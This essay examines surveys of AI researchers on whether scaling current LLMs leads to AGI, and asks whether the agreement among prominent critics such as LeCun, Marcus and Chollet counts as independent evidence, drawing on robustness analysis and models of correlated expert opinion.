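Younger researchers in the Højer survey were more likely to call current systems intelligent. About 56% of students and 48% of postdocs did so, whereas 77% of senior researchers disagreed. About 86% of computational linguists and 73% of those who gave AI as their main field did not agree that the systems are intelligent. Cognitive scientists were more likely to agree, at about 45%. Human-computer interaction was the only field in which a majority agreed, but it had just eight respondents.

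These differences over what to call present systems are statistically significant but modest. Højer and colleagues report a Cramér's V of 0.16 for career stage and 0.27 for field, on a scale where 0 means two answers are unrelated and 1 means one completely determines the other. They found no significant difference by career stage or field on the question about *future* systems, which is more relevant to the LLM route.

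Answers to both questions did vary with research goals. The 16% of respondents who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely to call current systems intelligent and to expect future ones to be intelligent. People who study how technology and society affect each other were more likely to disagree strongly. Researchers may work on machine intelligence because they think it is within reach, or they may hope it is within reach because they work on it. We cannot separate these explanations with a single survey.

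The overall result depends on who was surveyed. Van der Weij reports that 77% of respondents to the AAAI survey put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Staff at OpenAI or Anthropic might answer very differently about scaling, though one could object that their employers' businesses depend on the answer.

Geography has a similar effect. In the 2022 survey, 61% of respondents in the United States thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, NLP's main scientific society. If everyone outside the United States answered as the non-Americans in the sample did, giving Americans a weight of 35% would lower the overall figure from a narrow majority of 51% to about 46%.

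### How far non-response could move the results

Field emailed about 1,090 people, and about one in ten responded. If the 111 respondents were a random sample, the 95% interval around his 27% would run from about 19% to 35%. But people decide for themselves whether to answer, and their reasons may be related to their opinions. Suppose that a share a of the people invited agree with a statement, and that they are k times as likely to reply as everyone else. The share of replies that agree is then:

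k·a / (k·a + 1 − a)

If people who agree were twice as likely to reply, a result of 27% would mean that only about 16% of those invited agreed. If they were half as likely to reply, the true share would be about 43%. Even the higher figure is a minority, so moderate bias would not reverse the result, but the view could be a fringe opinion or one that nearly half the field holds.

The other surveys have similar problems. Michael and colleagues found that 37% of their respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, where arguments about scaling were common. Højer and colleagues advertised their survey on social media and academic mailing lists, and many people quit after the opening questions about their background. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were probably more interested in the concept of intelligence than the average researcher. Both teams also advertised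 through the Association for Computational Linguistics, so some people may have answered both surveys.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of this kind, used more careful sampling. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. They checked for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless warn that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would reach various milestones, not which methods would get it there, so their results cannot confirm or refute the 76% figure.

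### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues' survey is most useful here as evidence of how strongly wording affects answers. One group of respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, but the second forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. The preceding questions also differed, as only the second group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

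The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Respondents who named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put the same point 34 years away. The four surveys about current methods asked respondents to judge different technologies and different goals. If a change of format can double a forecast, small differences among those surveys mean very little.

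| Survey | Technology in question | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Established techniques, scaled up with this century's resources | Any important practical problem in NLP | 17% think it is enough |
| Højer and colleagues, 2024–25 | Future systems based on technology similar to current LLMs | Intelligence, as each respondent understands it | 40% expect it |
| AAAI, 2025 | Current AI approaches, scaled up | AGI | 76% think it unlikely or very unlikely |
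| Field, 2025 | Existing machine-learning paradigms | Better research than the best human scientists | 27% think it is possible |

The AAAI result is also ambiguous because people attach very different probabilities to words such as "unlikely". Someone who gives scaling a 30% chance of reaching AGI might choose that word, and so might someone who gives it 5%. Suppose half of the sceptics meant 25%, the other half meant 5%, and everyone else gave scaling a 60% chance. The average would then be 26%, much higher than LeCun's description of scaling as a dead end implies. Asking respondents for a probability would have avoided this problem.

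Someone can also doubt current methods and still think AGI may arrive fairly soon, as Hassabis does. This may be why many researchers rejected scaling in 2022, while a large sample surveyed the following year gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047.

### Opinions from before the systems of 2026

Researchers change their minds quickly when the technology changes. In Grace and colleagues' surveys, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT appeared, it moved to 2047. Forecasts for some specific milestones, however, moved later between 2016 and 2023. Opinions from early 2025 could therefore easily be out of date by late 2026.

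Højer and colleagues closed their survey in January 2025, one month after o3's result on ARC-AGI-1 and well before models caught up with classical planners. Those later results are relevant to two of the failings that respondents selected most often, planning and adaptability. Respondents also chose generalisation tests, a category that includes ARC, more often than any other measure of intelligence (37%). GPT-6 Astra's scores give those who chose them some reason to reconsider. However, 62% of respondents believed that no adequate test of intelligence exists, and a high score on any benchmark might not change their minds.

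No 2026 survey of researchers appears to include a comparable question. A repeat would be most informative if it went to the same people. Some who ticked planning in 2024 may now accept that LLMs can plan, and their answers would show whether they had become more confident in LLMs as a route to AGI or now had another objection, such as the lack of continual learning.

Even an up-to-date majority could be wrong. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can check how reliable their probabilities are. Experts also disagree widely about nearer events. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, experts estimated the chance that AI would by 2040 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of them put it at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

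## Why critics with different methods reach similar conclusions

Most surveyed researchers doubt that current methods will lead to AGI, but a survey can't show whether they reached that view independently or from the same evidence. The best-known critics have published their reasons, and their methods differ widely. Marcus began with experiments on infants, Kambhampati with planning programs, and Sutton with algorithms that learn from reward. If these methods led them separately to the same conclusion, their agreement would be substantial evidence for it.

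### Who objects to what

The table shows what the seven critics assert or deny in their papers, essays and interviews. A dash means that a point plays little part in a critic's argument, not that the critic rejects it.

| Critic | LLMs lack an adequate world model | They fail on unfamiliar problems | They cannot plan reliably | Text is a poor thing to learn from | They learn too slowly or stop learning | They need explicit symbols or programs |
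|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Asserts | — | Asserts | Asserts | Asserts | Denies |
| Marcus | Asserts | Asserts | Asserts | — | — | Asserts |
| Mitchell | — | Asserts | — | — | — | — |
| Chollet | — | Asserts, less strongly since o3 | — | — | Asserts | Asserts |
| Kambhampati | — | Asserts | Asserts, unless a separate program checks the plans | — | — | Asserts, for checking |
| Sutton | Asserts | — | — | Asserts | Asserts | Denies |
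| Bender | — | — | — | Asserts | — | — |

At most four critics support any one of the six objections. The four who stress unfamiliar problems are different people from those who object to learning from text. This split is partly a matter of emphasis, since LeCun often complains that no robot can do a new chore the first time it is asked.

Critics who use the same words can also mean different things. LeCun uses "world model" to mean a learned simulator of the physical world. Marcus wants explicit knowledge of objects and people, some of it built in, and Sutton wants an agent to learn what follows from its own actions. V-JEPA 2 is a step towards LeCun's goal, but it lacks the symbols Marcus wants, and its weights stop changing after training, which Sutton rejects. "Planning" is just as ambiguous. Kambhampati's tests supply all the rules, whereas LeCun is concerned with situations where nobody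 has written them down. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success against classical planners therefore weakens Kambhampati's early claim much more than LeCun's.

The critics disagree about where LLMs should fail. LeCun said in October 2026 that LLMs excel at predictable sequences such as code and mathematics (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). But Marcus and Kambhampati drew much of their evidence against LLMs from puzzles and formal problems of roughly that kind.

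Their verdicts also differ in scope. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that Marcus considers LLMs useful but has his own complaint that nobody can really align them. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes LeCun as saying that the models "we have today" will "absolutely" not reach human-level intelligence. Taken literally, this claim covers only present models, and many people at the AI companies would accept it.

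### Whether the objections reduce to one

Most of these criticisms might still follow from one idea, that an LLM does well at a task to the extent that the task resembles its training data. The Manhattan networks failed after a forced turn because their training routes contained few wrong turns. GPT-4 failed in base 9 because people seldom write in base 9. A language model can't control a household robot well because text contains little information about how cloth and water move. On this view, continual learning matters because it would let a model train on new situations.

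*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), for example, tested two small models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on artificial tasks that required a fixed number of reasoning steps. Both models got every answer right when the task took two steps, as in their training examples, and almost none right when it took any other number. The study concludes that they had learned a narrow template instead of a procedure that works at any length. However, the leading models are far larger, and GPT-5 has written a valid plan of 1,729 steps.

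The idea is also hard to test. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) suggests that an LLM may beat people at a task because it met many examples in training, and may fail on a puzzle with an unfamiliar twist that people would handle. Both suggestions are plausible, but together they can explain any result, because critics can say a task was close to the training data if the model passes and far from it if the model fails. The idea can be tested only if someone estimates closeness beforehand, as McCoy and colleagues did when they predicted that common ciphers would be easier than rare ones. If critics call ARC-AGI-3's private games familiar only because GPT-6 Astra won them, they are no longer making a prediction.

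*What Kind of Reasoning* raises the possibility that a model can combine several approaches from its training data and become more robust than any one of them would make it. The model could then handle a task unlike any of its training examples.

How closely a task resembles the training data explains the critics' complaints about brittleness well, but their other complaints only in part or not at all. If a model's training data covered every task that anyone would ever set it, Marcus and Mitchell would lose most of their case. Chollet would still attribute the model's skill to the data its developers supplied rather than to intelligence, and Kambhampati would still want a separate program to guarantee that each plan was correct. Sutton would object that the model imitated people and had no goal, and Bender that it processed the form of language without understanding its meaning.

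People, like LLMs, depend on past experience. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave the same questions about causes and effects to 142 people and 46 LLMs. Both groups often failed when the wording changed in seemingly arbitrary ways, and the models tended to struggle with the same questions as people. People averaged 71%, while gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers most resembled theirs, averaged 61%. If people share this weakness, the critics' common objection must be that LLMs have it to a greater degree.

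### When agreement counts as evidence

In the philosophy of science, *robustness analysis* means checking whether a result survives a change of model or method. The population biologist Richard Levins defended the practice in 1966 with the phrase "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", which Bycroft (2010) quotes in *Going Outside the Model*. The lies are the simplifications in every model. If models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

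The standard example is a pair of equations for x prey and y predators:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

In a simple predator-prey model, prey multiply at rate α and predators die at rate γ, while β and δ describe the effects of hunting. The populations balance at γ/δ prey and α/β predators. A poison that kills both species at rate ε lowers α by ε and raises γ by ε, so it leaves more prey and fewer predators. With α = 1, β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the balance is 50 prey and 10 predators. An ε of 0.2 changes it to 70 prey and 8 predators. Lehtinen explains in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that modellers got the same surprising result after they let the prey take cover. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) report in *Robustness analysis* that others got it by simulating individual animals.

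In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea from models to methods of every kind. He required the methods to be at least partly independent, and warned of "illusory robustness" when people assume independence without good evidence. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober took up this concern in 1993, arguing that rival models of one system can't be logically independent, because if one is true the others are false. They added that when models agree, the cause may be "something common among the frameworks" and not a fact about the world. For example, all the predator–prey models assume that predators depend on their prey, so in a lake where the predators lived mainly on something else, fifty versions could agree and all be wrong. Houkes and colleagues conclude that the number of agreeing models does not by itself strengthen a result.

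Defenders of robustness analysis make a more modest claim. Michael Weisberg answered Orzack and Sober in *Robustness Analysis* (2006), and Lehtinen has since proposed explicit rules. An assumption matters less if the result still follows without it, and the assumptions that remain in every version matter more. By these rules, the critics' shared conclusion can't depend on a belief in symbols, which LeCun and Sutton reject, or on the poverty of text, an argument Marcus hardly uses. It may depend on something that all or most of them take for granted.

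Lehtinen also distinguishes agreement among experiments, which is itself empirical evidence, from agreement among models, which still needs evidence that their common core is true. Wu, McCoy, Mitchell and Kambhampati, each with their own colleagues, found GPT-4 brittle on quite different tasks, so their agreement is good evidence of its brittleness. The claim that no system built around an LLM will become AGI rests on arguments, so agreement about it is weaker evidence.

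In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon (2017) use a case from biology to show that even experiments can agree because their methods, which look different, share a fault. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists used several methods of preparing bacteria for the microscope and saw a new structure, which they named the mesosome. Most now think the preparation created it. A shared assumption is harmless if it is very well established, as the physics of light is, but not if it is open to dispute.

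Agreement among critics is stronger evidence when their findings are independent. Suppose four findings are each three times as likely if LLMs have a lasting defect as if they don't. If the findings are independent of each other given whether the defect exists, the ratios multiply, and the four together are 81 times as likely if it does. If all four only reflect the weaknesses of GPT-4, the last three add little to the first. Most of the brittleness experiments of 2023 and 2024 included GPT-4 or models of its generation, so their agreement is better evidence about those models than about LLMs in general.

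### A defect that all of them noticed

The simplest explanation for the critics' agreement is that LLMs have a serious and lasting defect. If so, people with the opposite interests should notice it too, and critics should become less confident when the defect shrinks.

Hassabis meets the first condition, since his company sells LLMs and his list of their gaps resembles the critics'. Only some of the critics meet the second. Chollet and Kambhampati, who test models regularly, both revised their claims when reasoning models appeared. LeCun's view has barely changed. In April 2026, after GPT-5 had matched a strong classical planner, Brown University (2026) reported a lecture in which he treated LLMs as essentially a dead end. He can fairly reply that his main concern is the physical world, where progress has been slower.

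Marcus can give that answer less easily, because his argument was about unfamiliar problems, and models have improved on those. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that high benchmark scores are not the same as real-world flexibility and that developers can often game the benchmarks. This is a good reason to doubt that AGI has arrived, but anyone who counted low scores as evidence against LLMs has to give high scores some weight too.

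### Shared studies and mutual citation

If the critics relied heavily on each other, the same few studies and names should recur in their work. They do in Marcus's. Marcus, in *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, listed the events of 2025 that he considered devastating for LLMs:

| Marcus's evidence | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, then the *Mirage* paper | Experiments on LLMs and unfamiliar problems |
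| GPT-5 came late and disappointed him | A judgement about one product |
| Sutton thanked him for his critiques and agreed | A second critic's opinion, with different reasons |
| Karpathy said AGI was a decade away | A forecast from someone who called the remaining problems tractable |
| Hassabis attacked an OpenAI researcher's claims about mathematics | A dispute over hype |

Only the first row contains new experimental evidence about how LLMs generalise. Those experiments also overlap with earlier ones, and Marcus notes that many of the people behind the Apple paper had written a previous critical paper. An investor likened the Apple paper's critique of LLMs to Marcus's, and Marcus added that it was like Kambhampati's too. A reader who meets Apple, Marcus, Kambhampati and Sutton in four different articles may think there are four separate objections when there are fewer.

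Mutual citation can explain why these critics have grown more confident, but it cannot explain their original doubts, which predate the papers of 2025. Marcus was writing about neural networks in the 1990s, Chollet published his measure of intelligence in 2019, and LeCun set out his design before ChatGPT existed. A proper test of the explanation would compare the reference lists of all seven critics, since a single post by Marcus shows only whom he cites.

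### The human yardstick

Many critics judge machines by how people learn. Brenden Lake and three colleagues set out the best-known version of this standard in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They wanted machines to build causal models, to start with something like an infant's grasp of objects and other minds, and to form new concepts quickly from old ones. In one of their examples, a DeepMind program played the video game Frostbite for about 924 hours, while the people it was compared with played for two hours.

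LeCun also compares AI with people in his examples of a ten-year-old and a teenage driver, as does Chollet in the Core Knowledge he assumes in his puzzles. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that LLMs resemble the fast, automatic system in Daniel Kahneman's account of the mind, and that AI should combine such a system with a slower, deliberate one, as people do. Anyone who judges LLMs by this human standard will notice their slow learning and lack of common sense, whatever method they use.

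Comparing models with people is appropriate if AGI means matching people, but a system could match people's results without using their methods. Lake's standard concerns how a system learns, whereas OpenAI's definition concerns only what work it can do. Critics can also compare machines with an idealised person, although real people make mistakes too. The people tested in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* got 29% of the questions wrong. Mitchell is unusual among the seven critics in regularly testing people as well as models.

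The shared comparison with human performance explains only part of the agreement, because it does not fit two of the critics. Kambhampati usually compares LLMs with classical planners, and Bender's argument about form and meaning does not depend on how well people perform.

### Who gets heard

The agreement among these seven people is partly a selection effect, because journalists and readers look for critics of LLMs. Even if only one researcher in five held this view, a list of seven critics would still be unanimous.

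The bluntest criticisms may also be more likely to be repeated. LeCun called it "complete BS" to count on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, according to Brown University, and Marcus's titles include "Game over" and "A Knockout Blow". Mitchell mostly declines to forecast, which gives headline writers less to quote. Marcus's list includes Karpathy's ten-year estimate but omits his qualifying view that the problems are tractable. Showing how common this is would require a count of press coverage by strength of opinion.

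Surveys offer a partial check because they include people whom journalists haven't interviewed. They also find widespread doubt, so the doubt is not a product of which critics journalists choose to interview. But a respondent who answers "unlikely" may hold a much milder opinion than LeCun's.

### Budgets, reputations and rival companies

In Field's small 2025 survey, academics and people in industry gave almost the same average answer, with industry slightly more sceptical. Academics can't afford to train the largest models, which might make them prefer to believe that size is not what matters, but that bias should have made them the more sceptical group.

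Having a rival company doesn't clearly predict a critic's verdict either. LeCun, who has one, judges LLMs harshly, but so does Bender, who has no comparable stake. Chollet also has a rival company, yet he has conceded more than most critics. A financial interest can still affect how widely an opinion spreads. Gamble's interview with LeCun is friendly, for example, and her investment firm, Zetta, has a stake in his company, AMI Labs.

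Reputation is probably a stronger influence for Marcus. In the same post where he declared the game over, he told readers that he had seen this moment coming for years and invited them to join almost 85,000 subscribers. Someone who has defended a prediction in public for decades finds it hard to give up. This is a reason to give more weight to Marcus's evidence than to his confidence, though it doesn't show that the prediction is wrong.

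### The same questions for the optimists

Optimists at the AI companies also agree with one another, and some of their agreement clearly reflects a real trend. The best evidence for that trend comes from tests designed by the sceptics Chollet and Kambhampati, who had no wish to make LLMs look good. For that reason, GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 is more persuasive than a high score on a company's own benchmark would be.

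Proponents of LLMs as a route to AGI draw on evidence that overlaps at least as much as the critics' does. Their general case relies on scaling laws, a few well-known benchmarks and METR's time horizons, so a mistake in METR's method would affect many forecasts at once. They also share a measure of success, performance on tasks with answers a program can check, which favours the work LLMs do best.

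Selection is probably stronger among the optimists. People who expect LLMs to reach AGI have more reason to join a company that builds them, and those who stop believing this have more reason to leave, as LeCun did. Lists of critics are also unstable. In October 2025 Marcus counted Karpathy among the people who had dashed hopes for LLMs, and seven months later Karpathy joined Anthropic to work on pretraining. The optimists also have far more money at stake. Hassabis's doubts are informative because they go against his company's interest, and a critic's praise for an LLM is informative for the same reason.

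### How many opinions the agreement is worth

Statisticians can put a number on the cost of dependence. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, each estimate has the same error variance σ², and the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average is:

(σ²/n) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

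m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu) takes this formula from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985).

| Correlation ρ | Ten critics count as | A hundred critics count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the critics' opinions have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent opinions, however many critics there are. At a correlation of 0.5, the maximum is two, and going from ten critics to a hundred adds less than a quarter of an independent opinion.

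These correlations are illustrative and were not measured from the critics. Measuring them would require many forecasts by the same people on questions that have since been resolved. Broomell and Budescu report average correlations of 0.60 among managers and sales staff who forecast *Time* magazine's advertising, 0.76–0.79 in medicine and 0.82–0.96 in economic modelling. But these figures measure how closely the experts' answers agreed, and good experts agree partly because they are right. The formula uses the correlation between their *errors*, which may be much lower.

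Broomell and Budescu's model also shows how people can agree without influencing each other. It treats an opinion as a weighted average of pieces of evidence plus random error. If two experts each use a single, different piece of evidence, their opinions are still as correlated as the two pieces are, apart from the random error. Critics who never read each other's work could therefore agree because the experiments they read all tested GPT-4.

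They also describe the psychologist Robin Hogarth's result that adding a person who thinks differently from the group can help more than adding the most accurate person available. By that rule, an engineer who builds LLMs and doubts them would add more than an eighth academic critic.

### One diagnosis and five cures

LeCun, Marcus, Chollet, Kambhampati and Sutton would each build something different, which makes their agreement about large language models weaker evidence. Their theories are not all mutually exclusive, but LeCun and Marcus can't both be right about symbols. If a critic is wrong about what to build instead, readers might also trust that critic's judgment of language models less.

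In another respect, the critics' disagreement strengthens their case. None of them has an interest in making a rival's design look necessary, so loyalty to one school can't explain why they all reject the LLM route. The conclusion also holds if any one of their theories is true. Suppose five theories of what LLMs lack each have a 10% chance of being right. If they are incompatible, at most one can be true, so the chances add up to a 50% probability that one is right. If they were compatible and independent, the probability that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

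The 10% is arbitrary, and the calculation assumes that if a theory is right about what LLMs lack, LLMs cannot lead to AGI. That assumption might be wrong, because developers could train an LLM to acquire the missing ability. Kambhampati was right that the LLMs of early 2024 could not plan by themselves, but reward training then produced language models that could.
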